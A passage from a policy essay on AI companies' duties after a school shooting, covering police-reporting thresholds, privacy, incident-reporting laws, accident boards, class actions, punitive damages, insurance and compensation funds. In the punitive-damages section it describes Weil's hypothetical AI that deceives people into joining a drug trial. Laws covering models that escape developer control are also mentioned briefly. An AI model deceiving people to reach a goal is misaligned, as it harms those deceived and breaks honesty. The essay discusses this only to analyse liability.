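These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. Under the strict threshold, reviewers correctly clear 99.5 percent of the innocent people they read about, yet more than nine in ten of their reports are wrong. Loosening the threshold leads them to report more innocent people for each extra dangerous user, 133 when moving from strict to middle and 500 when moving from middle to loose. No threshold catches the two dangerous users the software never flagged.

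Police also won't stop every dangerous person reported to them. If they stop a third, the strict threshold prevents three attacks and the loose one prevents five. Under the loose threshold, 1,900 more innocent people face a police inquiry, or 950 for each additional attack prevented. I think many people would accept that if the inquiry were a polite conversation at the door, but far fewer would if it regularly led to armed officers, psychiatric detention or a permanent record. So the right threshold depends heavily on what the police do next, which no AI company controls.

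The result also depends on how many users are dangerous, which nobody knows. If there were two instead of 20, the loose threshold would produce one or two correct reports among about 2,000.

This arithmetic is a strong argument against a law requiring companies to report everything their software flags, but a much weaker defence of the decision in June 2025. By the time about a dozen employees were debating whether to call the police, the company had already filtered out nearly all of the harmless users. Cases that divide trained staff are few, and they must be dangerous much more often than flagged cases in general. A rule requiring a report whenever the company's own threat investigators recommended one would add relatively few false alarms. It would also have required a report in this case, if the families are right about what the investigators recommended.

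### What the police would receive

US federal law has long required online services to report any apparent child sexual abuse images they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearing house that passes reports on to the police. Services don't have to search for such images, but many do. NCMEC received about 36 million reports in 2023 and about 20 million in 2024. Much of the drop came from a change that let companies combine related reports.

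A 2024 Stanford Internet Observatory study, based on interviews with people in the police, industry and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), found that officers were overwhelmed by reports of online child sexual abuse and struggled to tell which ones would lead them to a child in danger. Two reports could look identical when only one involved someone who was abusing a child. Many reports lacked basic information, such as who had uploaded the file. Interviewees estimated that about 5 to 8 percent of reports led to an arrest. Police in other countries that receive NCMEC's reports have had similar trouble. Of the 4,192 reports that Irish police received from NCMEC in 2020, only 852 contained actual abuse material, according to figures that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties obtained.

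The law's incentives explain part of this. A large company that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence, but there is no penalty for reporting too much, so any sensible legal department will report whatever looks doubtful. A duty to report threats with the same one-sided penalty would push companies toward the looser thresholds in the table, whatever the legislature set.

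Reports of threats would probably be wrong more often than reports of abuse images. An abuse image is itself evidence of a crime, and software can recognise known copies, whereas a violent fantasy told to a chatbot is usually legal and takes skill to judge. But there would be far fewer threat reports. If each report in the example took ten hours to check, a country with 20 million users would need only about 11 full-time officers, even under the loose threshold. The police could handle that if somebody paid for the officers and the reports explained why a human reviewer was worried.

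OpenAI already reports users under American law. It sent NCMEC about 75,000 reports in the first half of 2025, up from under 1,000 in the first half of 2024. So in the month it decided not to call the police about one user, it was reporting thousands of others to NCMEC because the law required it to.

### The privacy objection

The strongest objection to a reporting duty is that people tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, and if they expect a police visit, some of the loneliest and angriest users will stop talking or move to a product that keeps no records. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy warns that a policy built around reporting raises fundamental privacy questions. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) favours transparency instead. This would mean making companies publish their rules and figures so that outsiders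 could judge how they had balanced privacy and safety.

Referring users to the police also has practical dangers. When OpenAI first described its referrals, Futurism asked how the company would find a user's location and how it would stop "swatters", who could pose as someone else and type threats to send armed police to that person's home. A referral may also harm someone the police clear. In 2014 Ontario's privacy commissioner found that some police forces had routinely entered suicide attempts in a national database that US border officers could search. Canadians who had never committed a crime were turned away at the border.

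Eby replied that a clear threshold would protect the companies too, because they would have no privacy concerns if they were "just following the law", paNOW reported. Canadian privacy law already lets a business disclose personal information in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. But a warning eight months before an attack is not obviously an emergency, so a cautious lawyer might well advise against disclosure. A statute would remove this doubt for the company. It would not protect the user, who loses the same privacy whether OpenAI acts voluntarily or under a legal duty.

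I think a better reply is that the surveillance already happens. OpenAI's software searches conversations, and its staff read some of them. The company can already call the police, under criteria that it wrote and can change. A statute would at least let users know the rule before they type, and let their representatives debate it. But this reply works only if the statute also limits what companies may report. It could require a person to read the conversation before the company reports it, restrict the report to what the police need, and make the police delete the record of anyone they clear. C-34 requires the Commission to consider privacy rights when it writes its guidelines, but sets none of these limits itself.

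Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary who has advised Ottawa on online harms, told The Logic that the matter is "incredibly delicate" because there is "only so much that the government could set down in law". That is probably true of the threshold for reporting, since no statute can define a worrying conversation. The law could more easily set the procedure, such as who must read a case, who may overrule them and whether they must write down why.

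C-34 does not require companies to search for harmful content, so, like the threat of damages, it could give them an incentive not to look. In practice, though, chatbots will have to detect violent intentions to break off the conversation and suggest a crisis line. A company's software could therefore recognise a threat, send the user a phone number and never show the conversation to a person. Californian therapists who have personally heard a serious threat cannot avoid their duty under *Tarasoff* so easily.

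### Reports about the company's own failures

A report to the police about a user is meant to stop a particular attack, and it doesn't show whether the company's safeguards work. Several of OpenAI's failures, such as missing the second account, were unrelated to its threshold for contacting the police. If the plaintiffs are right, ChatGPT also gave the attacker practical help. Incident-reporting laws are meant to bring such failures to a regulator's attention. Three major ones now exist, and the question is whether the Tumbler Ridge attack would trigger any of them.

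California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. These incidents include "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". A risk is catastrophic only if the model is likely to contribute materially to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or over $1 billion of damage in a single event. The model must also do so in one of a few ways, such as by helping to make a biological weapon, by acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a human did it, or by escaping its developer's control.

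The Tumbler Ridge attack does not meet this test for several reasons. Eight people died and 27 were wounded, a total of 35, which is below the threshold even if every wound was serious. A human carried out the attack with guns. The law also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and outside estimates put GPT-4o below that.

New York's RAISE Act takes the same approach. The version the legislature passed in 2025 defined a safety incident as "a known incidence of critical harm" or an event showing an increased risk of it, and set the threshold for critical harm at "the death or serious injury of one hundred or more people". Amendments agreed when the governor signed the bill brought its definitions close to California's. The law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

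The European Union's AI Act comes much closer. It defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident involving an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms, including "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health". Companies with the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents. If ChatGPT gave the attacker practical help, a European regulator could reasonably call that a serious incident.

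OpenAI would still have had ways to avoid or limit reporting. The deaths happened in Canada, and it is unclear whether companies must tell EU regulators about harm outside the EU. Models already on the European market before August 2025, as GPT-4o was, have until August 2027 to comply. The definition also concerns what an AI system did, but people decided not to call the police, so a company could report the chatbot's answers and leave out what its managers knew.

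None of the three laws would clearly have required a report on the attack, and none covers the decision that the families complain about most. The American thresholds reflect legislators' fear of a model that helps kill hundreds of people or acts on its own, so a failure that contributes to eight deaths in a small town falls below them. A better definition could simply require a company to report whenever it learns that someone it had flagged for violence later killed or seriously injured a person. OpenAI knew this about the Tumbler Ridge attacker within days of the attack.

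### Investigators who are not looking for someone to sue

A company chooses what to write in its report to a regulator. In aviation, independent investigators also examine accidents. When an airliner crashes in Canada, the Transportation Safety Board investigates without needing a minister's order. Its investigators can seize wreckage and records and compel people to give evidence. The board may not assign blame or decide who is liable, and courts generally cannot use its opinions or the statements witnesses give it, so pilots and engineers have less reason to hide their mistakes. The board publishes its findings, and ministers have 90 days to reply to recommendations addressed to them.

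The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a similar board for algorithms in 2016. For Tumbler Ridge, such a board could have read the messages from June 2025 and interviewed the staff involved without waiting for a judge to decide whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty. It could also study cases that ended well. To judge a reporting threshold, investigators need to compare what happened to the people OpenAI reported with what happened to those it only banned, and a lawsuit about one attacker would not produce that comparison. The board could send its recommendations to every AI company, including those that Eby's staff thought had weaker standards.

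A public inquiry could do some of this, but only if a government that may share the blame agrees to hold one. A standing board would start investigating automatically and keep its specialists from one case to the next.

The United States has tried something like it for computer security. The Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022 on the model of the American air-accident board, investigated how Chinese hackers broke into US officials' email through Microsoft. Its 2024 report called the intrusion preventable and the company's security culture inadequate. Microsoft cooperated, but the board had no power to compel anyone to do so. Some members worked for technology companies, and in January 2025 the new administration dismissed the whole board.

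An AI board would face difficulties that air investigators do not. A plane crash is usually obvious, but a chatbot's role in a killing may stay hidden unless the company or a journalist reveals it. The board would also have to wait for the criminal investigation or work around it. An aviation treaty settles which country leads an investigation and gives the aircraft maker's country a part in it. No such treaty covers AI, so a Canadian board would depend on OpenAI's cooperation or on the American courts.

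The Digital Safety Commission could partly fill the gap, because the federal cabinet could order it to hold hearings or write a report on online safety. C-34 would also let a company's employees write to the Commission and ask it to keep their names confidential, which the staff who disagreed with the June 2025 decision could not do. But the Commission would also have the power to fine companies, and engineers are likely to be less frank with an agency that can punish their employer. That is a good reason to keep the investigators separate, as aviation does.

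For the residents of Tumbler Ridge, the biggest difference between these options is who gets to read the results:

| Route | Who receives the information | What a resident could read |
|---|---|---|
| Report to the police | RCMP | Usually nothing |
| C-34 safety plan | Digital Safety Commission | The company's criteria and the number of police reports, but not the circumstances |
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027 |
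| EU AI Act | The EU's AI Office | Usually nothing |
| Accident-style board | The board | A full public report |

Some of this secrecy is justified. Nobody should be able to read about a teenager whom OpenAI reported and the police cleared, and a published list of warning signs would help the next attacker avoid them. But C-34 would also keep secret which companies people complain about. Anyone in Canada could write to the Commission about a company's safety measures, but anything the Commission published about the complaint would have to conceal which service it concerned. If a parent in Tumbler Ridge complained about ChatGPT, parents elsewhere would not learn from the Commission that the complaint was about ChatGPT.

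## Paying for AI harm that is spread too thin for a lawsuit

A duty to report may prevent some harm, but it doesn't compensate anyone for the harm that still happens. Lawsuits can compensate people who can prove large losses. But an AI company can also cause harm that is tiny for each person or that nobody can trace to its source.

Suppose a company charges a million people $20 each, or $20 million in total, for an AI feature that does not work. If a lawsuit costs $5,000, suing and winning would leave a customer $4,980 worse off. A lawyer on the usual one-third fee would earn $6.67, and even California's small claims courts charge at least $30 to file. So nobody sues, and the company keeps the money.

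Some large losses also go without a lawsuit, such as the lifetime earnings that the surviving students of Tumbler Ridge might lose. A remedy that works for small losses may not help these students, because their obstacle is proof, not the cost of suing.

### What a class action changes

In a class action, one or a few people sue on behalf of everybody with the same complaint. If the case over the useless feature costs $3 million to run, that is $3 a person instead of $5,000, which makes it worth bringing. The company then faces a claim for the whole $20 million.

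Getting the money to the victims is harder. If the company settles for the full $20 million and the lawyers take $5 million, $15 is left for each person. In many settlements people have to file a claim to be paid, and a 2019 US Federal Trade Commission study found that only about 4 percent of those who received a notice did so. At that rate, 40,000 people would collect a total of $600,000. If the agreement returned the rest to the company, it would have paid $5.6 million for $20 million of harm. Other settlements give the remainder to charities. In 2013 Google agreed to pay $8.5 million over the privacy of about 129 million users, or less than seven cents each, and nearly all of it was to go to lawyers and six organisations.

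A class action also cannot create a claim that the law does not recognise. The businesses that lost trade after the Los Angeles gas leak sued as a class, but their claim still failed. The credit bureau TransUnion wrongly labelled 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. In 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled that only the 1,853 whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses could recover damages in federal court. The others had the same false label in their files, but the court found that this was not a concrete injury. A woman might face the same result if Grok made a sexualised image of her but nobody can show that anyone saw it.

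Many companies' terms of service also bar customers from joining class actions. The Supreme Court upheld such a clause in 2011, in a dispute over a $30 charge on a phone that AT&T had advertised as free. OpenAI's terms for American consumers contain one too. People who never used ChatGPT have not agreed to it, so they are in a better position than customers to join a class action.

### Making a company pay for the cases it escapes

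Even a class action that recovers every dollar of the harm deters a company only if the company expects to face one. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) calculated in *Punitive Damages* that if a company causes harm H and has to pay only with probability p, the award should be H divided by p.

Suppose the company could have prevented the $20 million harm for $5 million. If there is a 10 percent chance that anyone will find out and sue successfully, ordinary damages cost the company an average of $2 million, so doing nothing is cheaper. Under the rule, the award would be $20 million ÷ 0.1, or $200 million, which raises the average cost to $20 million and makes prevention cheaper. Of the $200 million, $20 million is compensation and $180 million is punitive damages.

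Polinsky and Shavell conclude that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages only when the wrongdoer had a significant chance of escaping liability. American courts instead consider how reprehensible the conduct was and how rich the defendant is, which can lead to the opposite result. Under Polinsky and Shavell's rule, a company whose tanker spills oil in plain view would owe no punitive damages, however reckless the crew, while a company whose ordinary carelessness usually goes undetected would owe large ones.

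The Tumbler Ridge shooting was bound to be noticed, but OpenAI's part in it could easily have stayed secret. If the chance of exposure was one in three, the rule would triple the damages. Nobody knows the real chance, and a jury would have to guess it after the fact, when exposure tends to look inevitable.

The US Constitution limits the rule as well. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of punitive damages more than about nine times the compensation would be lawful. The rule reaches that ratio when p, the chance of a successful suit, is 10 percent, and p may be much lower for thinly spread harm. The court has left room for a higher ratio when an injury is hard to detect, the situation Polinsky and Shavell had in mind, so a plaintiff could at least argue for one.

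Even a punitive award of the right size has two problems. Polinsky and Shavell point out that the company's shareholders and customers bear the cost, and that the award often doesn't increase the punishment of the employees who were to blame. The money also goes to whoever sued, so if one of our million customers won a large award, the others would be no better off. A few American states divert part of such awards. Oregon takes most of the money, largely for a fund that compensates crime victims, and a state could set up a similar fund for people with thinly spread losses.

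### Disasters too large for anyone to pay for

Damages also stop working when the harm is extremely large. An article in Noema describes a hypothetical AI system that kills a million people. The award would bankrupt the company and exhaust its insurance, so the company has no financial reason to care whether the toll is one million or ten million. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes like this. His paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes charging companies for the risk earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases that came from the same kind of failure.

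Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the formula for one plaintiff's share:

S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> ÷ C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> ÷ E<sub>A</sub>)

N is the expected harm that no court could make the company pay for. C<sub>P</sub> is the plaintiff's own loss, and C<sub>T</sub> is the total loss that courts can compensate. E<sub>P</sub> measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is tied to the catastrophic risk. E<sub>P</sub> is 1 if precautions that halve the chance of the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut the catastrophic risk by only 10 percent. E<sub>A</sub> is the average of this measure over all the compensable injuries.

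Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug and, when it cannot find enough volunteers honestly, deceives people into taking part. Some fall ill and sue. Suppose deploying the system also carried a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. Valuing eight billion lives at $10 million each, the expected harm from that risk, N, is $80 billion. If the patients lost $50 million in total and one of them lost $1 million, that patient's share of N is 2 percent, or $1.6 billion. If that patient's injury was only half as closely tied to the extinction risk as the average patient's, the share falls to $800 million.

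The first problem is that the award would be 1,600 times the patient's loss and the total would ruin most companies. Courts would have to abandon their usual ratio, and a company that could not pay $80 billion would again have little reason to worry about the part it could not pay. In February 2026 Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in which Weil would combine the punitive damages with strict liability and with compulsory insurance that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities. The insurance would help companies pay, up to the amount insurers will cover.

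N is also hard to estimate. Weil suggests that evaluators test whether a system could cause particular disasters and how likely it would be to try, then add up the results. The total is a minimum, because nobody can list every way a disaster could happen. Juries would have to choose among expert estimates that might differ by a factor of a thousand, and the size of the award would depend directly on their choice.

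A company might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to such awards without reducing the larger risk. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* replies that the formula has to give heavy weight to how closely each injury is tied to the catastrophe. That is right in principle, but the strength of that tie is the hardest number to estimate. Weil also accepts, in a post for the Institute for Law & AI, that liability does not work well against dangers that are unlikely to cause a smaller accident first, and that it cannot sensibly hold a company responsible for provoking its rivals into a reckless race.

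Critics such as Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung therefore see lawsuits mainly as a way to fill the gap until governments regulate. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability addresses the core problem directly. The objections above support the critics' view when the harm is extinction. They are weaker for more ordinary harm, where some evidence supports the estimates.

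The formula's N could be harm that is too thin to compensate, as well as a catastrophe. Suppose a court set N at the nearly $19 million that the surviving students of Tumbler Ridge Secondary might lose in earnings. A plaintiff with 5 percent of the compensable losses would receive about another $950,000. OpenAI would pay for the students' losses, which is what deterrence requires, but students who had not sued would get none of the money.

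### Who pays, who proves and who receives

The Trump administration has embraced AI liability as a way to enforce safety, setting up fights over who pays, according to Eastland (2026) in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. A House Democrat has proposed a draft bill that would make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Senate negotiators want to impose a duty of care on AI companies while overriding state AI laws, Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Suits like those over Tumbler Ridge would depend heavily on whether the override reached ordinary state injury law.

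None of this settles what to do about people who will never sue. The main options differ in who pays, what a claimant has to prove and who gets the money:

| Option | Who pays | What a claimant must prove | Who receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The company | Harm and its cause, but not carelessness | People with a claim of their own |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, out of the company's premiums | Whatever the liability law requires | The same people, with less risk that the money runs out |
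| Industry levy and fund | All the companies that pay the levy | That they meet the fund's criteria | Anyone the rules include, possibly a whole town |
| Standing for organisations | The company | A breach of the law, sometimes with no individual loss | The public through a court order, or the people the organisation represents |

Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Noema's article proposes applying it to advanced AI, as the law already does to "housing wild animals or blasting dynamite". Plaintiffs would not have to argue over what a careful AI company would have done, but they would still have to prove that the AI caused their loss, which is usually the obstacle when harm is thinly spread.

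Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, suggests shifting some of this burden to the company. If an AI system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, the court would presume a defect unless the company shows that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. This makes sense because the company has the records, but it still requires a plaintiff who knows that the system harmed them.

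A strict liability rule also has to specify who is liable. International nuclear treaties make the reactor's operator solely liable, so that victims have a single party to pursue. According to Tran's *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), Germany and Austria objected to this arrangement during the drafting of one treaty because it lets a negligent supplier escape liability. Tran sees a further problem with AI, because the company that deals with the public may be a small business using someone else's model. Hilbert would instead divide the cost, much as the American "superfund" law makes each polluter of a toxic site pay its share of the clean-up. In Tumbler Ridge there is little question of whom to hold liable, because OpenAI built the model, ran the app and reviewed the account.

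#### Insurance

Compulsory insurance can pay for harm when the company responsible cannot. Insurers can also require precautions as a condition of cover, but they accept only some risks. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) sets out criteria for insurable risks, including that losses happen by chance and that insurers can estimate their likelihood and severity. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) expects private insurers to cope, under strain, with AI disasters costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, but not with much larger ones. It also expects them always to struggle to price criminal misuse. The Tumbler Ridge attack was a crime by a customer, so an insurer might well have excluded it.

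Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, describes insurers as already pulling back. If companies cannot buy cover, a law requiring it is in effect a ban. The companies could instead insure each other. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, proposes a mutual insurer that would enforce standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool money for safety research. Companies that pay for one another's failures have a reason to watch one another closely, but they also share an interest in paying out as little as possible.

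A cap on liability can make insurance easier to sell. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours strict, limited and exclusive liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents, meaning that the developer alone pays, without proof of fault, up to a cap. Victims or taxpayers would bear any losses above it. An insurer pays only when its customer owes somebody money, so compulsory insurance doesn't help the million people with $20 losses unless another rule gives them a claim.

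#### A levy and a fund

The nuclear treaties back up their liability rules with money from several sources. For the Paris Convention, which covers much of western Europe, Tran lists at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from the member countries together, a total of €1.5 billion. Courts in the country where the accident happened hear the claims. A similar treaty on AI would have sent the Tumbler Ridge cases to Canada, as OpenAI wants, so how much it helped the bereaved parents would depend on whether it also set the compensation amounts.

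The American vaccine programme is closer to a suitable model for compensating thinly spread harm. A tax on each dose, set at 75 cents for every disease it protects against, goes into a fund. People who fall ill after a vaccination must claim from the fund before they can sue the manufacturer. An official table lists injuries and the time within which each must appear. If a claimant's illness matches the table, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. Hilbert notes that about 60 percent of awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding on the cause.

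OpenAI estimates that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, which Hilbert calculates is 630,000 people. If the chatbot made things worse for one in 100 of them, 6,300 people would be affected, and very few could prove it in court. A levy of 25 cents a year on each of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would raise $225 million, enough for 4,500 awards of $50,000.

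But the table would be hard to write. A severe allergic reaction within hours of an injection has few other explanations, while a psychotic episode after months of conversations with a chatbot has many. A strict table would exclude most of the people the chatbot hurt, and a generous one would pay many people whose illness it didn't cause. The Dutch childcare scheme appears to have been too generous in this way. Tran expects disputes even over what counts as an "AI incident".

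A flat levy also charges a careful company as much as a careless one. The government could raise the rate for companies with more incidents, as workplace injury insurance does, but companies would then gain by hiding incidents, so the levy would need a duty to report them, which current laws mostly lack. Tran's main objection is that a state guarantee could leave taxpayers with the losses while AI companies keep the gains. Vaccines protect everybody, which justifies a state guarantee for a vaccine compensation fund, but AI companies work for profit. A fund that relies on the levy alone avoids this problem but might run out after a large disaster.

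For $20 losses, paying individuals is a mistake however the fund raises its money, because checking a claim would cost more than the claim is worth. The fund would do better to spend the money on something that helps the victims as a group, which for the Grok images might be a service that finds and removes them. The fund would need spending rules as firm as those for the opioid settlements, or its money could be diverted to other uses, as states did with tobacco settlement money. With such rules, it could also pay for a youth centre in Tumbler Ridge, which no form of liability would fund.

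### What European law covers

The European Union has gone further than the United States or Canada in rewriting its liability rules for AI. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, once each member country has put it into national law. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims can hold the maker liable for a defect without proving carelessness, and courts can order the maker to disclose evidence. If the technology is so complex that a victim would have excessive difficulty proving the defect or its causal role, the court can presume either one once the victim shows that it is likely.

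If the Tumbler Ridge attack had happened in a Swedish town, with a chatbot released after that date, the bereaved and the wounded could claim that the chatbot was defective. So could a witness with a medically recognised psychological injury, whether or not they had ever used it. The company could not reduce what it owed by blaming the attacker or the police, because the directive does not let another party's conduct cut the maker's liability. This gives claimants a considerable advantage over those in California, where such arguments can reduce the award for grief.

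But the directive compensates only people, not organisations, so the school district and the town council would get nothing. It also would not compensate anyone whose only loss was privacy, equal treatment or trade, so it would not help most of the women in the Grok images. The failure to call the police would also fall outside it, because that was a managers' decision, not a defect in the product.

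The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 to make it easier to show that a company's carelessness had led to an AI system's harmful output. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims who need to prove carelessness still depend on national laws, which vary. The directive probably would not have covered the decision about the police either, because it dealt with what AI systems produce.

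The Representative Actions Directive, in force in member countries since June 2023, is the closest the EU comes to a remedy for small losses spread across many people. It lets government-approved organisations, such as consumer associations, sue companies that break certain EU laws, including those on product liability, data protection and AI. An organisation can seek an order stopping the conduct without showing that any consumer lost money or that the company was careless. It can also seek compensation for a group. Each country decides whether people must opt in to the group or are included unless they opt out, though people from abroad must always opt in.

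Someone still has to pay for the case. The directive also discourages punitive damages, so organisations can add up the million $20 losses but cannot make a company pay extra for the times it escaped liability. The law protects people as consumers, so it helps customers who bought a useless feature much more than the neighbours of a dangerous user. A judgment is also hard to enforce if the company has no assets in Europe. Pi and colleagues describe how the American facial-recognition company Clearview AI has largely avoided paying fines from several European data protection authorities by arguing that it is outside their jurisdiction.

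### Why affected communities seldom shape the response

Most responses to AI harm involve neither a court nor a fund. Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, examined what happened after 1,060 incidents in a public database that volunteers maintain. They sorted the responses into four kinds, and an incident could have more than one:

| Response | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
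| Acknowledging the harm, for example in a company statement | 54% |
| Finding out who was responsible, for example through an investigation or lawsuit | 47% |
| Reform, such as a design change or new law | 28% |
| Remedy, such as a fine or compensation | 15% |

Companies or other perpetrators made a public statement, such as an apology or a denial, in 51 percent of incidents, but only 6 percent led to compensation. The database draws mainly on news reports, so it misses private settlements, and some of the incidents probably did too little harm to warrant payment. A language model classified the responses and agreed with human coders on the type of action 87 percent of the time. With that error rate, the figure for something as rare as compensation could be quite inaccurate, but the gap between statements and compensation is too wide for these errors to explain.

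Affected people appear in the data mostly as protesters and plaintiffs. Users who suffered harm brought legal action in about 8 percent of incidents, and non-users in under 3 percent. Neither group took part in any recorded design or policy change, and almost no incident showed any sign that anyone had consulted them. Xiao and colleagues attribute this partly to the harm itself, since people find it hard to organise when harm is diffuse or its legal status is unclear. Affected people also lack money, visibility and institutional support. When compensation comes, companies and lawyers negotiate its terms. Public protest rarely connects to any formal process that could act on it.

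Xiao and colleagues write that regulators and advocacy groups started lawsuits more often than affected people did, but this does not fit their own figures. They count lawsuits by users in 84 incidents and by non-users in 27, compared with 44 for advocacy groups and 23 for regulators. People harmed by AI do sue, but they have no say in what happens afterwards.

Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that an AI product often combines one company's data, another's model and a third's app, so each can blame the others, and a victim may not know whom to ask for a remedy. They distinguish stopping a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it, and argue that a party's power in the supply chain affects which of these it can obtain. A hospital that buys AI in bulk can put pressure on its supplier, while individual customers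 have influence only in large numbers.

Their analysis is conceptual and does not measure how often each party succeeds, but it helps explain a town's position. They sort participants into six roles, from the suppliers of computing power to the users, and none of the six fits a student in Tumbler Ridge who never opened ChatGPT. Such a student cannot cancel a subscription or switch to a competitor. OpenAI ran the whole chain in this case, so it was clear whom to ask, but the residents still had no way to make the company listen.

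### Seats for residents and agreements with a town

A fund could give residents some of that power by reserving board seats for them and letting them vote on who qualifies and what the money pays for. Residents would need more than one or two seats, because a lone resident among officials and company representatives would lend them legitimacy but could be outvoted every time. A national board could not have a member for every town, so people from several places harmed by AI failures could share its seats.

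The economics that prevents lawsuits also makes it easy for the industry to capture, or take control of, such a board, which is supposed to hold it to account. Suppose a small change to the rules would exclude 100,000 people who would each have received $300. The companies paying the levy would save $30 million, so they could afford lawyers, studies and years of lobbying to get the change. At every meeting, their team of professionals would face a volunteer from a small town. No excluded person would spend more than $300 to stop the change, and most would never hear of it.

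Residents on the board would therefore need pay, their own staff and independent advice. Choosing them by lot from applicants would stop a company or a ministry from picking agreeable ones. The fund could publish every vote and bar members from working for the companies for some years after they leave the board. A further safeguard could follow the EU's rule that consumer organisations suing across borders must be non-profit and independent of businesses with an interest in the case.

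A binding agreement between a company and a town can do more for a single place. The best model comes from the Exxon Valdez spill. Although the rest of the legal response was slow, the company that runs the Alaskan oil terminal signed a contract within a year to fund a citizens' council, whose members represent Cordova and other affected communities, as well as fishing and Alaska Native groups. The contract lasts as long as oil flows through the pipeline and guarantees the council's independence and access to the terminal. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 then required such councils. The council commissions its own research and has pressed for safer tankers and tug escorts.

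The oil companies still pay for the people who monitor them, and the two sides periodically renegotiate the amount. A council that fears for its budget may soften its criticism without anyone asking it to. A town can come to depend on the money in the same way, and that risk would be greater in Tumbler Ridge, where a single large donor could soon be paying for much of what young people do after school.

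Oil also has to pass through Prince William Sound, so the company expected to deal with the same communities for decades. OpenAI has no such tie to Tumbler Ridge. No AI company could sign an agreement in advance with every town where a user might turn violent, and after an attack it would probably sign only to settle a dispute or repair its reputation. Towns that host data centres have more bargaining power, but companies can keep residents out of those talks too. Pi and colleagues describe how, in Peculiar, Missouri, confidentiality agreements that the company required stopped elected representatives from telling residents about a planned data centre.

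A signed agreement also may not be carried out. In another case, disabled people in Idaho challenged the formula the state used to set their care budgets, and in 2017 they won a court order to replace it. Idaho had not fully carried out the order by 2026.

An agreement with Tumbler Ridge would have to allow for all of this. OpenAI could pay the whole sum into a trust at the start, so that it couldn't withhold money from a council that criticised it. The text should be public, and any resident should be able to enforce it in a British Columbia court. The agreement should not affect the lawsuits. The town would be negotiating with a far richer company, so the province would need to pay for the town's lawyers and let the town instruct them.
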